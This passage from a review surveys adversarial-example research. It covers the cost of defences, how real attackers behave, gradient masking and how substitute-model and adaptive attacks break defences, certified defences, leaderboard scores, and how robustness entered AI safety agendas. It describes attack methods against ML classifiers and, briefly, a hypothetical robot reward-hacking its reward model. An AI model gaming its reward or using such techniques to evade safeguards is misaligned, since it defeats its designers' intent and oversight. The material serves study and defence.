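A defence that costs some ordinary accuracy may still be worth having if attacks are frequent enough. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the ordinary accuracy of the undefended and the defended model, $R_0$ and $R_1$ their accuracy under attack, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. Overall accuracy is then $(1-p)A + pR$ for each model, and the defended one is ahead when

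$$p\,(R_1-R_0) > (1-p)(A_0-A_1)$$

Rearranging gives the break-even rate:

$$p > \frac{A_0-A_1}{(A_0-A_1)+(R_1-R_0)}$$

Gilmer and colleagues took their example from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), in which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained a network on attacked images and also penalised it for scoring an image and its attacked copy differently. On ImageNet, against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, the network classified 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Its ordinary accuracy fell to 72%. Gilmer and colleagues report that the defence breaks even when 7.1% of inputs are attacked. With a gain of 27.2 points under attack, that figure implies a loss of about 2.1 points of ordinary accuracy, since 2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) is roughly 0.071.

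The same comparison can rule a model out entirely. Kannan and colleagues also tried a version of ordinary adversarial training, which scored 3.9% under attack. It did better than the undefended network under attack and better than their new method on ordinary images, but at every value of $p$ one of those two models did better overall.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the gain counts ten times as much and the break-even rate falls to about 0.8%. So a developer who expects rare but very damaging attacks could reasonably accept the loss, provided they also expect attackers to use the kind of attack the researchers measured.

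In this case the problem was the measurement. In the same month that Gilmer and colleagues published, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the released version of the defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). They ran their attack for up to 1,000 steps, where Kannan and colleagues had allowed at most ten, and accuracy fell from the reported 27.9% to 0.6%. The attack took longer than on an undefended network, but it succeeded. If the released network had lost the same 2.1 points of ordinary accuracy, a gain of at most 0.6 points would mean that the defence broke even only if at least about 78% of all inputs were attacks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released.

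### Goodfellow's dissent

Ian Goodfellow co-authored both the critique and the defence used in its break-even example. He disagreed with his co-authors on one point in the critique, which gives his view its own subsection. The others thought that, intuitively, a classifier that makes errors on a larger volume of possible inputs should only be easier to attack. They also treated a rise in ordinary test error as a loss of security unless someone showed otherwise.

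Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. How often errors occur is what matters when there is no attacker, but when there is one, it matters more whether the errors are easy to find, whether many models share them (so that attackers can practise on their own copy), and whether the same error works repeatedly. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered image for each original. Together these altered images take up no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker can exploit these errors because their locations are predictable.

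The cat-and-dog classifier from the first section behaves this way. Random changes almost never fool it, but an attacker who knows the weights succeeds on the first attempt. A defence that removed the errors this attacker exploits could be worthwhile even if it added a larger number of errors in unpredictable places.

He also objected to the weight given to the ordinary test set, which in most academic benchmarks comes from the same source as the training data and needn't resemble the conditions a model will meet in use. He thought that optimising only for ordinary error was unrealistically optimistic in most cases, because it assumes there is never an attacker, and that optimising only for adversarial error was unrealistically pessimistic, because it assumes there always is one. He argued that developers should estimate the actual conditions and choose accordingly, and offered the break-even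 graph as one way to do this. In a footnote he defended research on small changes as basic science, which may bear on security later if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

In *A Research Agenda* (2019), he addressed the problem of repeated errors by proposing dynamic models as a defence against correlated attacks. If a model changes between queries, an error that an attacker exploited once may not occur again.

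Which side is right about a given system depends on its attackers. If they guess, how soon they succeed depends on how often the system makes ordinary errors. Goodfellow's criteria describe the danger better when attackers can compute gradients on the model or a good imitation of it.

### Birds and bicycles

Two months after the critique, Goodfellow and others at Google, with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, proposed a contest without the size limit. Under the rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), defenders would submit a model that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. Attackers would get the model's code and parameters and could submit any picture. Because there was no original image to copy a label from, the organisers planned to use human judges, and a picture would count only if every judge agreed that it was plainly a bird or a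 bicycle. One confident mistake on such a picture would break the defence.

Models could abstain on attackers' pictures without penalty, so to stop them from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each model to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, with no mistakes. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers. Google's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018) opened only a warm-up, in which defenders faced three attack methods known in advance. Two made small pixel changes, and the third shifted and rotated the picture.

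An undefended network that Google had trained on ImageNet kept 92.2% accuracy under the shifts and rotations, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks. These figures count only the 80% of pictures on which each model was most confident. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. In April 2020, the organisers were checking that entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, according to a status note reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

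The real contest seems never to have opened. The project's entry in the software directory Good First Issue, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, was updated in December 2025 and listed the last change to the code as September 2020. The perfect score is little evidence of robustness to unrestricted attackers, because Qin and Uesato knew which attacks to prepare for. Brown and colleagues had warned that the warm-up would attract defences tailored to its three attacks, and gave this as a reason for holding the real contest.

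### What attackers do to deployed systems

The critique rests largely on imagined attackers, in scenarios it describes as sketches. Better evidence came from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), by a group from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. At a seminar in 2022, several of those from industry had remarked that "real attackers guess". The group searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

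Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple evasion tactics that had been known for decades and still worked.

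However, the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. The attacker that Biggio and colleagues modelled keeps changing his file after it crosses the boundary, until the detector is confident that it is harmless. A phishing page built that way would not have been included in the sample. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods that could tell.

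They also describe obstacles that the standard rules leave out. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, which mix learned and hand-written methods. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries to map a model's behaviour, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers may not learn which of their actions caused it, or that a model was involved.

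Attack research usually measures an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

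Similar obstacles protect systems that watch network traffic for intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, that the system isn't designed to answer their queries, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another. It considers blind changes, which need neither access nor queries, the most practical attack. Its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it isn't independent confirmation.

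Interviews and surveys of practitioners give consistent but imprecise evidence about attacks on machine learning. The interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) estimated from a questionnaire that attacks on machine learning occur but are less common than ordinary security incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, and it was unclear who else would want to do the same. All these sources may undercount attacks, since *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on such systems are significantly more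 frequent than many practitioners realise.

A more recent paper, *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025), studied emails that staff at five companies reported over ten months. Each had passed every security layer in place before its recipient recognised it as phishing. This is roughly the reverse of the panda picture, since the machine missed something that a person could see. The study could only include emails that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many fooled both the security systems and the recipients.

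Some evidence counts against the critique. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied gradient methods to a system in commercial use. The attack uses the gradient to choose which positions in a file to change and what to put there, then tests many candidates and keeps the one that best serves the attacker. The paper addresses the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients by arguing that they could run much the same search with randomly chosen candidates. If so, an attacker could carry out a small-change attack without gradients by testing more candidates. Researchers carried out the attacks in this study, so it shows what criminals could do but isn't evidence that they have done it.

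In an incident from July 2026, attackers hid part of their change from people, a tactic whose role the critique had played down. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails in which attackers had inserted harmless text, hidden from the reader, to get past filters, including AI-based ones. The attackers used language models to produce the emails at scale. Spammers in 2004 padded their emails in the same way but left the padding visible. These attackers presumably hid it because a block of irrelevant prose would make the recipient suspicious. But they hid it only from the recipient, and they could add as much text as they liked to the filter's input, so a defence against small changes to that input would not have constrained them.

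## What has a decade of defending against small perturbations achieved?

The defence whose accuracy under attack fell from 27.9% to 0.6% was typical of its time. For about ten years, researchers have published ways to protect image classifiers from small changes to their inputs, and other researchers have broken them, often within months. Two approaches have lasted. Models trained with adversarial training now classify about three quarters of attacked images correctly on the most popular benchmark. *Certified defences* come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated bound alters the output. Both approaches usually reduce accuracy on images that haven't been attacked.

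### Hiding the gradient

Many of the broken defences worked by making the gradient useless. Most attacks follow the gradient, so this stops them even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. Researchers call this *gradient masking*, and OpenAI's 2017 post explains it with a thought experiment. A classifier reports that a picture is 99.9% likely to show an airplane and 0.1% likely to show a cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, so the attacker can work out which way to push. Suppose the classifier now reports only "airplane". A tiny change no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the classifier still gives every picture the same label as before, including the pictures it gets wrong.

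The cat-and-dog classifier from the first section shows how this can inflate measured robust accuracy. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.05 can lower a cat picture's score from 3 to −2. If the classifier reports only its label, the fast gradient sign method gets a gradient of zero and returns the picture unchanged. Anyone who tested the classifier this way would conclude that its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, although the attacker can still produce the picture that scores −2.

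To find that picture, the attacker trains a *substitute model*. He sends inputs to the defended model, records the labels it returns, and trains a smooth model to imitate them. Then he uses the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples and sends those to the defended model. The imitation doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the substitute has the right sign for 900 of the 1,000 weights. The changes to those 900 pixels lower the cat's score by 4.5, and the changes to the other 100 raise it by 0.5. The score ends up at −1, so the classifier labels the picture a dog. In this example, the attack works as long as the substitute gets more than 80% of the signs right.

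Few developers mask gradients on purpose. The post found that the two most promising defences of 2017, adversarial training as then practised and *defensive distillation*, both did it by accident. Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network gave, so that its outputs vary more smoothly. Adversarial examples built for an undefended network often fooled both kinds of model even when a direct attack failed. Adversarial training can lower the loss on attacked images by getting more of them right, or by flattening the model around the training images, which leads the attack used in training in the wrong direction.

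### Ten, nine and thirteen defences

Three re-evaluations showed how common such failures were. In the first, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors. They did this mainly by including the detector in the attack's objective, so that the attack searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then examined the nine defences at one leading conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks in the paper broke six of these completely and one partially, using two main techniques. When a defence included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values, the attack ran that step normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute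 the gradient. When a defence used randomness, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training.

By 2020, most researchers knew that they should test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all, although the inventors had tried to test them this way. They chose the defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so the count can't give a failure rate for the field. The 2018 result is better evidence of that rate, because it covered every defence of its kind at the conference.

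One of the thirteen, *k-winners-take-all*, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a slightly larger change. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, one version of this defence scores 18.5% on the standard test and 7.4% under a stronger attack. The leaderboard also lists an adaptive attack that reduced another version to 0.16%. Two defences lower on the leaderboard, from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, score 0.28% and 0.26%, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

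Defences still fail this way, although the drops are now smaller. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported record scores on the leaderboard's standard test for an add-on that suppresses small variations in the internal features of adversarially trained networks. Attached to the best network on the CIFAR-10 list, the add-on raised measured robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used a smooth approximation to get past the add-on lowered the score to 73.10%, which is worse than without it. On another CIFAR-10 network, the add-on raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the tailored attack lowered it to 68.94%. The same happened on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar test with a hundred categories, where RobustBench cut a score of 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the network's score without the add-on.

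### Why tests flatter a defence

A network typically contains many units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Fixing which units are on (passing a value) and which are off (outputting zero) reduces the network to weighted sums, which makes the worst small change easy to find. But a network with 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ on-off combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of these networks is NP-complete. This makes exact robustness checking NP-hard, so every known exact method becomes extremely slow on some large networks.

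When researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack, they get only an upper limit on the true figure. Any damaging change the attack finds proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed. Researchers who test their own defences also have little incentive to keep attacking once the measured accuracy looks good.

Athalye et al. listed warning signs that a model scores well because the attack is weak, not because the model is robust. One is the hardness inversion described earlier, in which black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Another is a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, since the longer search should do at least as well. Random sampling should not find errors that the gradient search missed. A larger size limit should make attacks more successful, and with no limit the success rate should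 be 100%, because the attacker could turn the picture into a different one. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates such checks by screening models before the main test for several signs of masking, including a gap of 0.15 between white-box and black-box results.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network against a one-step attack in 2014. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack with many steps called *projected gradient descent*:

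$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random change within the size limit. At each step it computes the gradient, moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and applies "proj", which trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit. The developer trains the network on the resulting images and repeats the process, so the attack always targets the current version of the network. Flattening the model around its training images works less well against this attack, because the attack recomputes the direction at every step.

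A common method of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, perturbs each image in ten steps of 2/255, within a limit of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this multiplies the compute needed for each round of training by about nine.

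Madry and colleagues' 2017 method is still the core of the best defences, and most of the later gains came from larger networks and more data. Their network scores 44.04% on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit. Other researchers reached 59.53% in 2019 by adding unlabelled photographs, and 70.69% in 2023 by adding 50 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 with 300 million.

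### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence avoids the problem of weak attacks because it proves a lower limit on robust accuracy. One early approach works out the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any permitted change. RobustBench lists a small network of this type with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. The standard attacks reduce the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. But the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

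*Randomized smoothing* works with much larger networks, because it treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks the network to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection this gives. Let the noise on each pixel follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and no other label has more than $p_B$, the answer stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

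$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, so $R$ is 0.64. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between cats and dogs, 0.64 away from the picture. If an attacker moves the picture halfway to that boundary, the "cat" share falls to about 74%, and it reaches 50% only at the boundary. With any other boundary that gives 90%, the "cat" share falls no faster, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of the network.

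The guarantee has practical limits. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The network also has to recognise objects through heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy. On ImageNet they certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

A radius that sounds large can also mean only a tiny change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.64, spread evenly, alters each number by about 3/255, well below the 8/255 that the leaderboard allows attackers. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 numbers, so the same change alters each by about 0.4/255, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. An attacker could alter a few pixels much more by concentrating the change on them.

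### The scores in late 2026

The best score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026 was the 73.71% from 2024, from a network that gets 93.68% of ordinary images right. It was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly better result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*: 74.97% under the same standard set of attacks, with 95.76% on ordinary images. Their network was not on the April list, so it has not had the same public scrutiny. However, they used ordinary adversarial training with a different type of network and added nothing that would obviously mask gradients.

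For ImageNet, the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a weak attack, then finished with a short stage on full-size pictures with a stronger one. The network scored 71.0% under attack and 83.9% on ordinary pictures. The top ImageNet entry on RobustBench scores 62.12% under attack, but it uses MeanSparse, so a tailored attack might lower that score too.

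| Test and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended network on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.0% |

The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with undefended ones. The robust networks had lower ordinary accuracy than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Papers on new defences rarely report this loss, because they usually compare the new defence with earlier ones. If the best undefended CIFAR-10 network gets everything wrong under attack, the break-even formula from the previous section shows that the leaderboard's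 top network does better overall only when at least 7.3% of inputs are attacks within the limit.

Work on the leaderboard has slowed. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024 when he compiled his comparison in July 2026. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which appeared in November, took 17 of its classifiers from the February 2025 version of the ImageNet list.

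People would not score 100% on these tests either. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their network got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would also correctly label every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

Some of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels said, and the team judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid for this reason. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The size limit was supposed to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, but on pictures this small it sometimes fails. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

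This comparison is rough, because it used three people who were not independent of the research. It also favours the people, because the perturbations were chosen to fool the network rather than a human. Still, a gap of about 17 points remained after much work on one small set of pictures. From hundreds of training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the network and data set became. Reaching human performance with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. They concluded that scale alone will not be enough and the field needs better methods. Wang and colleagues were more optimistic about scale on ImageNet, where they saw no sign of levelling off, but they tested a smaller perturbation limit and did not try to predict a ceiling.

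### Models that change while in use

All of these scores treat each attacked image as a separate event. Goodfellow's 2019 proposal, *A Research Agenda*, extends the test-set attack from the previous section by letting the attacker repeat the first mistake he finds. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is $r$ and he may send $m$ inputs, the search takes $1/r$ of them on average and all the rest cause errors. The error rate under attack is then

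$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

If a classifier has an error rate of 2% and an attacker can send it 10,000 inputs, he finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it 9,950 times, for a total error rate of 99.5%. To keep the total to 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in ten thousand. Goodfellow doubted that this is possible for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous. Adversarial training and certified defences don't help, because they still leave a fixed set of mistakes. Randomising the classifier's answers in a fixed way helps only partly, because if the most likely answer to some input is wrong, the attacker can repeat that input and succeed at least half the time.

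Goodfellow argued that a model has to keep changing after its developer deploys it. His simplest illustration was a classifier that memorises every input and refuses to answer if it sees the same one again. An attacker who keeps submitting the same misclassified input then succeeds only once, and the error rate under this attack is no higher than the ordinary one. Goodfellow did not intend this as a practical defence. The classifier would refuse to judge the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people, and an attacker could get around it by adding a little noise to each repeated input. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and succeed every time. He hoped for a model that changes unpredictably enough to make the attacker's knowledge out of date. He expected that it would also need other measures, such as limits on the number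 of queries and requests for human labels on suspicious inputs.

The idea has not produced a standard defence. Other researchers built systems that store past queries and flag new ones that resemble them, which is close to the memorising classifier with approximate matching. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Ryan Feng and colleagues (2023) used the systems' refusals to work out how different their queries had to be to avoid being flagged. This raised their attacks' success rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Goodfellow had predicted this arms race.

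A related group of defences adjusts the input or the model's parameters for each query, mostly to counter small changes rather than repeated mistakes. Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that none of the defences they tested was significantly better than a fixed model, and that some weakened the underlying model. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, also gives researchers no reason to pursue the idea, since it does not accept models that use randomness or run an optimization for each input. It excludes them because they are hard to test reliably, but this also rules out many of the designs Goodfellow had in mind.

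### How researchers now test a defence

In 2019, Carlini, Goodfellow, Madry and six others published the guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, run attacks until further steps make no difference, report ordinary accuracy, and release the code so that others can try to break the defence. A year later, Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used for most of the scores above. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can inflate a defence's score by tuning the attacks badly. One searches at random without using gradients, which helps expose gradient masking. AutoAttack lowered almost every published score its designers checked.

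The top scores are about a point apart, so even small departures from the standard test matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of the four attacks and used only a quarter of the test images. It warns that this makes its scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every new defence, as the corrections to MeanSparse show. RobustBench therefore marks entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable and publishes a second column with the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. In 2021, for example, researchers added a component to an existing robust network, and AutoAttack measured the new network's accuracy under attack at 71.28%. They were then able to use the substitute-model attack, which OpenAI's post had explained four years earlier. Adversarial examples built on the original network and transferred to the new one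 helped lower the figure to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

Tramèr and his co-authors found that no single recipe was enough to attack all thirteen defences they studied. For each defence, they identified the part meant to stop the attack, chose an objective that targeted it directly, and kept the attack as simple as possible so that they could tell why if it failed. Many of the original evaluations had used adaptive attacks that targeted the wrong component or were too complicated to optimize well. A failed adaptive attack is therefore evidence for a defence only if the people who ran it tried seriously to break the defence.

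## How did adversarial robustness enter AI safety research agendas?

Adversarial examples entered AI safety research through a problem that involves no human attacker. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five research problems that could be tested on the machine learning systems of the day. They focused on *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They supported work on security but did not cover it in the paper, nor did they cover privacy, fairness or economic effects.

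### A robot that cheats

Amodei and colleagues use the running example of a robot that cleans offices. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may learn to close its eyes. They call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a training objective in a way the designers did not intend. They give several causes, only one of which involves adversarial examples. An objective such as "leave the office tidy" is too abstract to write as a formula, so developers may train a neural network, now usually called a *reward model*, to do the scoring. Like an image classifier, this network can misjudge adversarial examples. If it gives a strange arrangement of furniture far too high a score, a robot that learns to raise its score may produce that arrangement.

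The robot then exploits the reward model's errors as a spammer exploits a filter's, although nobody wants it to. Amodei and colleagues describe the relationship as adversarial and lopsided, because the agent can keep adapting while the reward function, the defender in this threat model, stays the same. They suggest letting the reward function respond by searching for situations that the system rates highly and a person would rate poorly. They also suggest borrowing adversarial training from the image work, but warn that this would address only part of reward hacking. A robot that closes its eyes, for example, can earn reward without the reward model making a mistake, since no mess is visible.

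"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a system meets in use, as a separate problem from reward hacking. Its example is a robot that learned to clean in an office and applies the same habits on a factory floor. The paper sorted problems by what had gone wrong. With reward hacking, the designers have specified the wrong objective, and the system would misbehave even with perfect learning and unlimited data. With distribution shift, the objective is right but the training data was inadequate. A flaw in a learned reward therefore counted as a faulty objective. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, addressed flawed learned rewards in its own agenda in 2023.

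### A problem for the short term

In an OpenAI blog post of February 2017, Goodfellow and his five co-authors gave a different reason for interest in adversarial examples. They considered them a good aspect of security to work on because they were a concrete AI safety problem that people could address in the short term, but one hard enough to need serious research. Their main example was an attacker who puts stickers or paint on a stop sign.

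They also argued that adversarial examples gave AI safety researchers a problem they could study straight away. These researchers usually worry about whether agents far more intelligent than humans will behave as their designers intend, and adversarial examples showed that much simpler systems already failed to do so. The post cites experiments on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Changes to the screen too faint for a person to see could make an agent playing the video game Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved it up. Several widely used training algorithms produced agents with this weakness.

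This is an argument from resemblance. In both cases a system does something its designers did not want, but the causes may differ, and Goodfellow and his co-authors gave no reason to expect that a fix for one would also fix the other. They may have thought no reason was needed, since the post was partly an appeal for help and ends by inviting readers to join OpenAI. The post's short-term outlook was too hopeful, as the leaderboard scores of 2026 show.

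### Half of a robustness agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) brought human attackers fully into the field. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 list of accidents. The new agenda defined its subject much more broadly, as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare events. This definition had room for security. The paper discusses attackers under robustness and again under monitoring, where one concern is that somebody might plant a secret trigger in a face-recognition system. Another section, "external safety", covers cyberattacks on the organisations that run AI systems.

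One half of the robustness agenda concerns rare, extreme events that nobody planned, such as the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems set off a feedback loop that erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. The other half concerns adversaries, who might, for example, alter malware to get it past a detector.

The first half also uses the stop sign as an example, but without an attacker. A sign may be tilted or partly hidden, or a traffic officer may be holding it upside down, in which case the car should ignore it. Misreading such a sign can cause the same crash as misreading a doctored one. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the two halves might merge, since a system that withstands the worst an attacker can do might also cope better with unusual situations that nobody engineered. They proposed investigating this but did not test it.

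For the second half, they urged researchers to look beyond small ℓp changes, which dominated research then. They wrote that simplified problems help a field make progress, but that researchers may want to avoid concentrating too heavily on any one of them. They repeated some of Gilmer and colleagues' arguments, such as those about malware and copyright filters, and wanted more research on visible attacks and on attacks defenders don't know about in advance.

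They also pointed to conditions that favour the defender, which researchers had neglected. A self-driving car has several cameras, so a sticker that fools one may produce a picture that doesn't fit with the others. A company that keeps its model private can limit how many queries an attacker gets. But many of their technical suggestions, such as more training data, better adversarial training and stronger certificates, came straight from the existing work on small changes, so a laboratory already doing that work could follow much of the agenda without changing what it did.

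### The grants

Much of the safety funding for this research came from Open Philanthropy, a US funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, it gave MIT $1.43 million over three years for Aleksander Madry's research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". Nine more of its grants have the same stated purpose, word for word. Including four others with slightly different descriptions and one small contract, it made at least fifteen awards in this area, worth $6,078,207 in total.

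Some of the notices come from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, and they date four grants, the first to January 2021. *University of Southern California*, from August 2021, lists generalisation to unfamiliar data as an additional purpose. *Carnegie Mellon University*, from July 2022, lists only research on adversarial examples. *University of California Santa Cruz* dates the latest grant, which funded two graduate students, to January 2023.

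| Researcher | University | Award in US dollars | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | 1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | 730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | 590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | 575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | 343,235 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | 330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
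| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | 330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | 330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | 330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | 320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | 300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | 265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | 114,000 | Good Ventures |
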